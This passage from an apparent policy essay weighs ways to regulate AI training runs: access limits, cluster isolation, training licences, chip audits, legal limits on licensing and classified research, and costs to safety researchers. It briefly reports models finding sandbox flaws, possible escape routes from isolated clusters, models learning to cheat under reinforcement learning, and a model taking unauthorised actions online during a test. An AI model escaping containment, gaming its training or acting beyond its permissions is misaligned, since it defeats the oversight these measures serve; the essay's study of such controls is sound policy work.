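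A regulator could do the same for AI by limiting access. Before a training run starts, a developer can decide that the model will have no internet connection, no credentials for real systems and no way to send anything out except through a few named people. These limits don't require anyone to forecast what the model will learn. The developer could then widen access gradually and watch what happens, much as drug companies are advised under European guidance to leave time between dosing the first volunteers.

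The reply works very well for the university experiment. The model is small, the computer is offline, and the group can unplug it. Someone could still carry the model out on a memory stick, but anyone can already download the original from the internet, and the version trained to misbehave would add little to what a malicious person could make at home.

This kind of limit works less well for the reinforcement learning run. A sandbox can have flaws, as OpenAI discovered, and a more capable model is likely to be better at finding them. The limit may therefore weaken as the hazard grows, whereas a sample in a reactor can't learn to get around the cap on reactivity.

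The company could isolate the whole cluster, the connected computers used for the run, as well as each agent's sandbox. An agent that escaped its sandbox would still be inside the isolated cluster. But people have to bring in data, fix broken equipment and take out the finished model, and each of these is a possible escape route. Isolation also loses some of its value when the run ends, because someone can send the weights anywhere. Training safely in isolation doesn't show that a model will be harmless afterward, so the model needs a new assessment before it gets more access.

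The reply mostly fails for the coding model, because engineers want it to read the company's files, run programs and change code that customers will use. The developer can withhold some permissions and require a person to approve certain changes, but the engineers would have no use for a model with as little access as the university's offline one. A regulator would have to rely on tests, monitoring and the developer's ability to undo damage, which are the kinds of duties that come with a stricter tier.

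### Licences for training runs

Several proposals would require a government decision before work begins. Belfield would phase this in as models become more capable. Companies would first notify the government of frontier training runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a structured argument like those OpenAI now wants developers to write. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

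Independent bodies would also test the finished model, and a regulator could block its release. To find unreported training runs, auditors could check how data centres use their chips. One suggestion is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. Companies that refused oversight would be unable to buy enough advanced chips to train a frontier model.

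Belfield expects the extra burden to be small because companies already assess risks before spending so much money. He also assumed that only a few companies can do frontier runs, and that each does one or two a year. That was reasonable for pre-training in 2024 but fits reinforcement learning less well, since OpenAI started such training on several research models within two months in 2026. If each of those runs needed approval, a regulator with a small staff could easily build up a backlog like the one the NRC had with reactor renewals.

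The regulator would therefore need a deadline. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a run could start by default when the deadline passed, as a drug trial can, or had to wait for approval, as a reactor does.

Belfield also wrote that his proposals would be much less attractive if pre-training stopped driving progress, or if developers found ways to spread training across many smaller data centres. Because of the progress in reasoning models since then, a licensing system that covered only enormous clusters would miss more of the important work than it would have in 2024, though it would still have some use.

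Mark and Scher examine whether American courts would allow such a system. Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI. They think licensing could survive a legal challenge, provided Congress clearly authorises it. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts have wanted explicit permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance, and since 2024 they have no longer deferred to an agency's own reading of its powers. Mark and Scher think no agency now has the authority to restrict the training or release of frontier models.

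Speed is the larger difficulty. Before an agency can publish a significant new rule, the White House may take up to 90 days to review the proposal. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90 days. These steps can take up to eight months, or a year for a complex rule with a 180-day comment period, not counting drafting. OpenAI went from o1 to o3-mini in less time. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps, and Mark and Scher think it should.

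If courts decided that the First Amendment protects the development of AI models, a licensing system would also need safeguards. The agency would have to follow clear standards and decide promptly, applicants could go to court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. That last requirement is hard to reconcile with a safety case, in which the developer has to show that the work is safe. The NRC can refuse a reactor licence without proving that the reactor is dangerous. Mark and Scher think that courts might not require these safeguards if the rules didn't depend on what a model says.

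### Restrictions on research itself

Licences for training runs do little to stop ideas from spreading. A published method that cut the compute needed for a dangerous model tenfold would help everyone who read about it, including people without a licence. Mark and Scher therefore consider letting the government classify some AI research, which would make publishing it a crime.

Nuclear physics provides a precedent for keeping research findings secret. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues voluntarily withheld a paper showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes graphite a good material for a reactor. German scientists measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, but they could never get enough of it. After the war, the Atomic Energy Act made some nuclear weapons information secret from the moment anyone produced it, including people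 outside government.

The same approach to AI would conflict with the First Amendment much more directly than a licence for training runs would. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that restricted publication of his encryption program. Judges accepted that the source code, which programmers can read, was a form of speech, but the appeals court didn't extend that to object code, which is written for machines. The ruling isn't binding on other courts. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat training algorithms like source code. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument, and they expect courts to treat these more like object code.

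Academic research has the strongest protection, and commercial research may have somewhat less. If the government stopped a researcher from publishing, courts would treat it as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, and presume it unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people. It failed to show this when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to block a magazine article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

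Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The government would have more evidence now, but a break-in at Hugging Face is far less destructive than a hydrogen bomb. The government would also have trouble showing that the harm is "immediate", because a reader of a paper on reinforcement learning still needs thousands of chips, a good model and months of work to build anything dangerous.

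If Mark and Scher are right, American constitutional law already provides something like a lighter tier for AI research. The government could probably require a license to train or release a model, but it could rarely stop someone from publishing the method behind it. In the nuclear and drug industries, the lighter rules for research come from Congress and the agencies, which can change them.

### The cost to academic and safety researchers

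Any of these measures could harm AI safety research, but some would harm it much more than others. Thresholds for compute or spending would not affect the university experiment. Classification could prevent the group from publishing its result, so nobody outside the group could repeat the experiment or look for mistakes. Much AI safety research also uses the same methods as capability research. For example, a paper on how reinforcement learning teaches models to cheat has to explain how the reinforcement learning works.

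A university department that fine-tunes models probably can't spare the staff for record-keeping on the scale of GLP. A more reasonable duty for small projects, based on EPA's exemption for research chemicals, might be to write down the dangers they know about and warn the people working with the model, without having to file anything.

New York exempts universities for academic research, but Mark and Scher argue that a licensing system should cover powerful models in universities as well as in industry. That seems right in principle, since a dangerous model is no less dangerous at a university. An exemption for universities also does not help safety researchers elsewhere, such as those at METR and Redwood Research.

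Safety research can be hazardous too. Testers who look for dangerous abilities often use a company's strongest model with its safeguards removed, and two of the clearest accidents of 2026 began that way. An exemption based on purpose would cover both that work and the offline experiment. An access rule would treat them differently, and would also allow experiments like Anthropic's with flawed training environments, in which the model attacked only simulated systems.

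The access rule also has a drawback, because some questions can only be answered with a real internet connection. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and found that the model would take unauthorised actions online. The access rule would have put that test in the stricter tier, so the institute would have had to prove more before starting.
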